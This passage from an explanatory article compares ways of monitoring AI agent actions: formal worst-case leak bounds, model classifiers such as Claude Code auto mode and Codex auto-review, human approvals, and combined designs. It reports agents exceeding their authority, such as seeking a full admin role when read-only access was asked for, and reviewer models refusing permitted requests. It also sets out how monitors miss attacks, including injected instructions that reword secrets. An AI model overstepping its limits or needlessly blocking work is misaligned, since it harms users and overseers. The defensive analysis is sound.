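For a real run, the method builds a graph of such "and" and "or" steps and looks for the highest risk compatible with the individual probabilities. An exact search has to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false for n facts. The method instead tracks only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts, which turns the search into a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Ignoring the larger combinations removes constraints, which can raise the maximum but never lower it. The result is therefore "sound", meaning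 that it is never below the true worst case.

The bound is only as reliable as the error rates used to compute it. An engineer measures these on labelled examples and uses a cautious upper limit. For example, a redaction tool that makes no mistakes in 100 trials is given a failure rate of about 3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If the examples don't resemble the company's documents, the bound may be too low. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot change the error rates. That may not hold for the note to Alice, because an injected instruction could make the agent word a secret in a way the classifier tends to miss.

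The team tested the method on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, Intercode-NL2Bash and ATBench. At thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and at least 98.3% of its blocks were correct. At the 20% threshold on Intercode, a simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of those actions, and separate thresholds caught 71.6%. The average delay was 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. These results show that the approximation is accurate, but they don't show that it stops real leaks, because the team generated the classifier's probabilities at random and left out runs too complex to solve exactly.

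Long runs are a problem for any worst-case method. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is 100%, and the monitor has to block it or ask someone. Knowing how the errors are related can tighten the bound, but then someone has to vouch for that information too. The trusted set also has to include the classifier's measured error rates, the rules for how each command moves data, and the solver.

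### Letting a model give the verdict

A model can also decide directly whether an action is acceptable. Claude Code's auto mode, which Tether's developers used for comparison, works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers. The first covers read-only tools and actions the user has specifically pre-approved, and the second covers edits inside the project folder. Both run without review. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

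The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tools' results. This keeps the agent's justifications from influencing the classifier and prevents text planted in a web page from reaching it directly. But without the tools' results, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that identifier or made it up.

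Review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

OpenAI's auto-review for Codex reviews only actions that need to go beyond Codex's sandbox, which require approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that gives or refuses this approval in the user's place. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals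 and asked the user after the other three.

The companies published these error rates:

| System | Test set | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% blocked needlessly |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% refused |
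| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% missed |

The two systems faced different tests, so the table doesn't rank them, and the 17% is only nine of 52 actions. Results also depend heavily on the workload. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. This account is second-hand and covers 253 actions, but it suggests that the 17% figure is not a reliable basis for planning.

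In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Formal rules leave open what a vague request permits, so these errors occur in the cases where the classifier is most needed.

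Models also make mistakes on questions that a formal engine answers exactly, such as whether an address is Alice's, so an operator gains nothing by asking a model those questions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, another authorisation engine. Qwen3.5-27B decided 99.1% of them correctly. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model designed to apply written policies, refused 174 of the 767 permitted ones.

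This treatment adds the model, its instructions and the code that selects its input to the trusted set for whatever the model decides. Neither company claims a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like theirs ever to provide "deterministic guarantees".

### Asking a person

The employee could read the note before it goes out. This is a safeguard only if the approval covers exactly what the employee read and expires after one use, as Agenra's approvals do.

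Products also offer broader approvals. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. If the employee approved "sending email" for the session, the agent could later send a different note without anyone reading it first. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI went further and allowed every command beginning with `python`, which lets an agent run any program it can write in that language.

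People also stop reading permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they don't agree to everything.

An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work on a coding task with Claude Code. Partway through, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

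Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so careful engineers on a live system may do better. Unless Anthropic chose the timing at random, part of the decline could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions. But the gap is too large for these objections to easily explain. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, so sending every action to such a reviewer after the model would have added almost no protection.

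The trusted set now includes the person, their attention, and the screen, which must display exactly what the tool will do. A person's attention is most useful for a few decisions that are easy to read and hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, runs auto mode widely, but its platform engineering manager set it not to approve emails and Slack messages automatically. The note to Alice is a good candidate for manual approval too, while the thousandth shell command of the day is not.

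### A contract to verify, or harm no rule describes

The argument against model verdicts is that they can't be verified without an exact specification of what the model should allow. Improving the model can also make it miss attacks that it used to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode on synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Narrowing a formal policy that evaluates each call separately can't make it allow a call that it used to block.

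The case for letting a model judge an agent's actions is that a formal monitor cannot stop harm that breaks no stated rule. Anthropic reports that when one of its staff asked Claude Code for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A rule could forbid assigning that role, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand, and it would also block an administrator who might legitimately ask for the role. Tether's developers likewise found many runs that could be judged only by reading their content.

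Each argument correctly identifies the other's weakness. The first is decisive for rules that people can state exactly, because a model adds errors and no benefit. For other rules, the realistic alternative to a fallible model is often a tired person or no check at all, so the potential damage from a wrong verdict matters most.

### A model that can only narrow the policy

The operator can limit that damage by requiring two approvals. Let F be the set of actions that the formal policy allows at a given moment, and M the set that the model accepts. If the monitor allows only actions in both, then

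allowed = F ∩ M ⊆ F,

whatever the model answers. Suppose engineers have proved that no sequence of actions permitted by the formal policy sends a second email. The model can remove actions from such a sequence but can't add any, so the proof still holds even if an attacker controls every verdict the model gives. The model stays outside the trusted set for the stated rules and is trusted only for the judgement that no rule expresses.

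The formal check should come first, because it is fast and avoids running the model on requests that would fail anyway. But if it also counts the email, a refusal by the model uses up the employee's one permitted send. If it doesn't count the email, another call may use the permission before the model answers. The monitor can avoid both problems by reserving the send until the model answers, as Agenra does while it checks its two lists. However, a veto can break rules that require something to happen. If every email must be followed by an entry in an audit log, the model must not be able to refuse the entry.

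Claude Code has part of this design. Before consulting the classifier, the program applies rules that deny an action or require asking the user, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. Anthropic's *permission modes* states that deny rules hold in every mode. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use them to ban recursive deletes and let the classifier judge what remains, Vorwerck reports. But when no rule mentions an action, the classifier's approval is enough for it to run. The operator would also need default deny to ensure that the model can only restrict actions.

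In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox stays the same and only the reviewer changes. The reviewer's approval lets an action out of the sandbox, so a wrong approval removes a restriction. An operator can contain the damage from a wrong approval with outer limits that the reviewer cannot lift, such as a network proxy with a fixed list of destinations.

A model that can only narrow the policy can still make the agent much less useful. When Jing and colleagues required both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve each request, Safeguard vetoed the one request that Qwen had wrongly approved, along with 171 legitimate ones. Some refusals result from unusable output rather than judgement. In another of their tests, the reviewer had to report its findings in a fixed format, and Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of 160 requests. Each failure blocked the action and would have looked like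 caution in a count of blocked attacks. Forcing the output into the right format made every answer usable, but some were still wrong.

In the employee's case, formal rules could fix Alice as the recipient, allow only one email, require the summary to match the tool's output, and limit the note to 200 characters with no digits. A model would then check the note. The employee could overrule a rejection by the model, but not one by the formal rules. If the model and the employee both missed a leak in the note, Alice might learn that the biggest client gets a third off, but she would not receive the price table.
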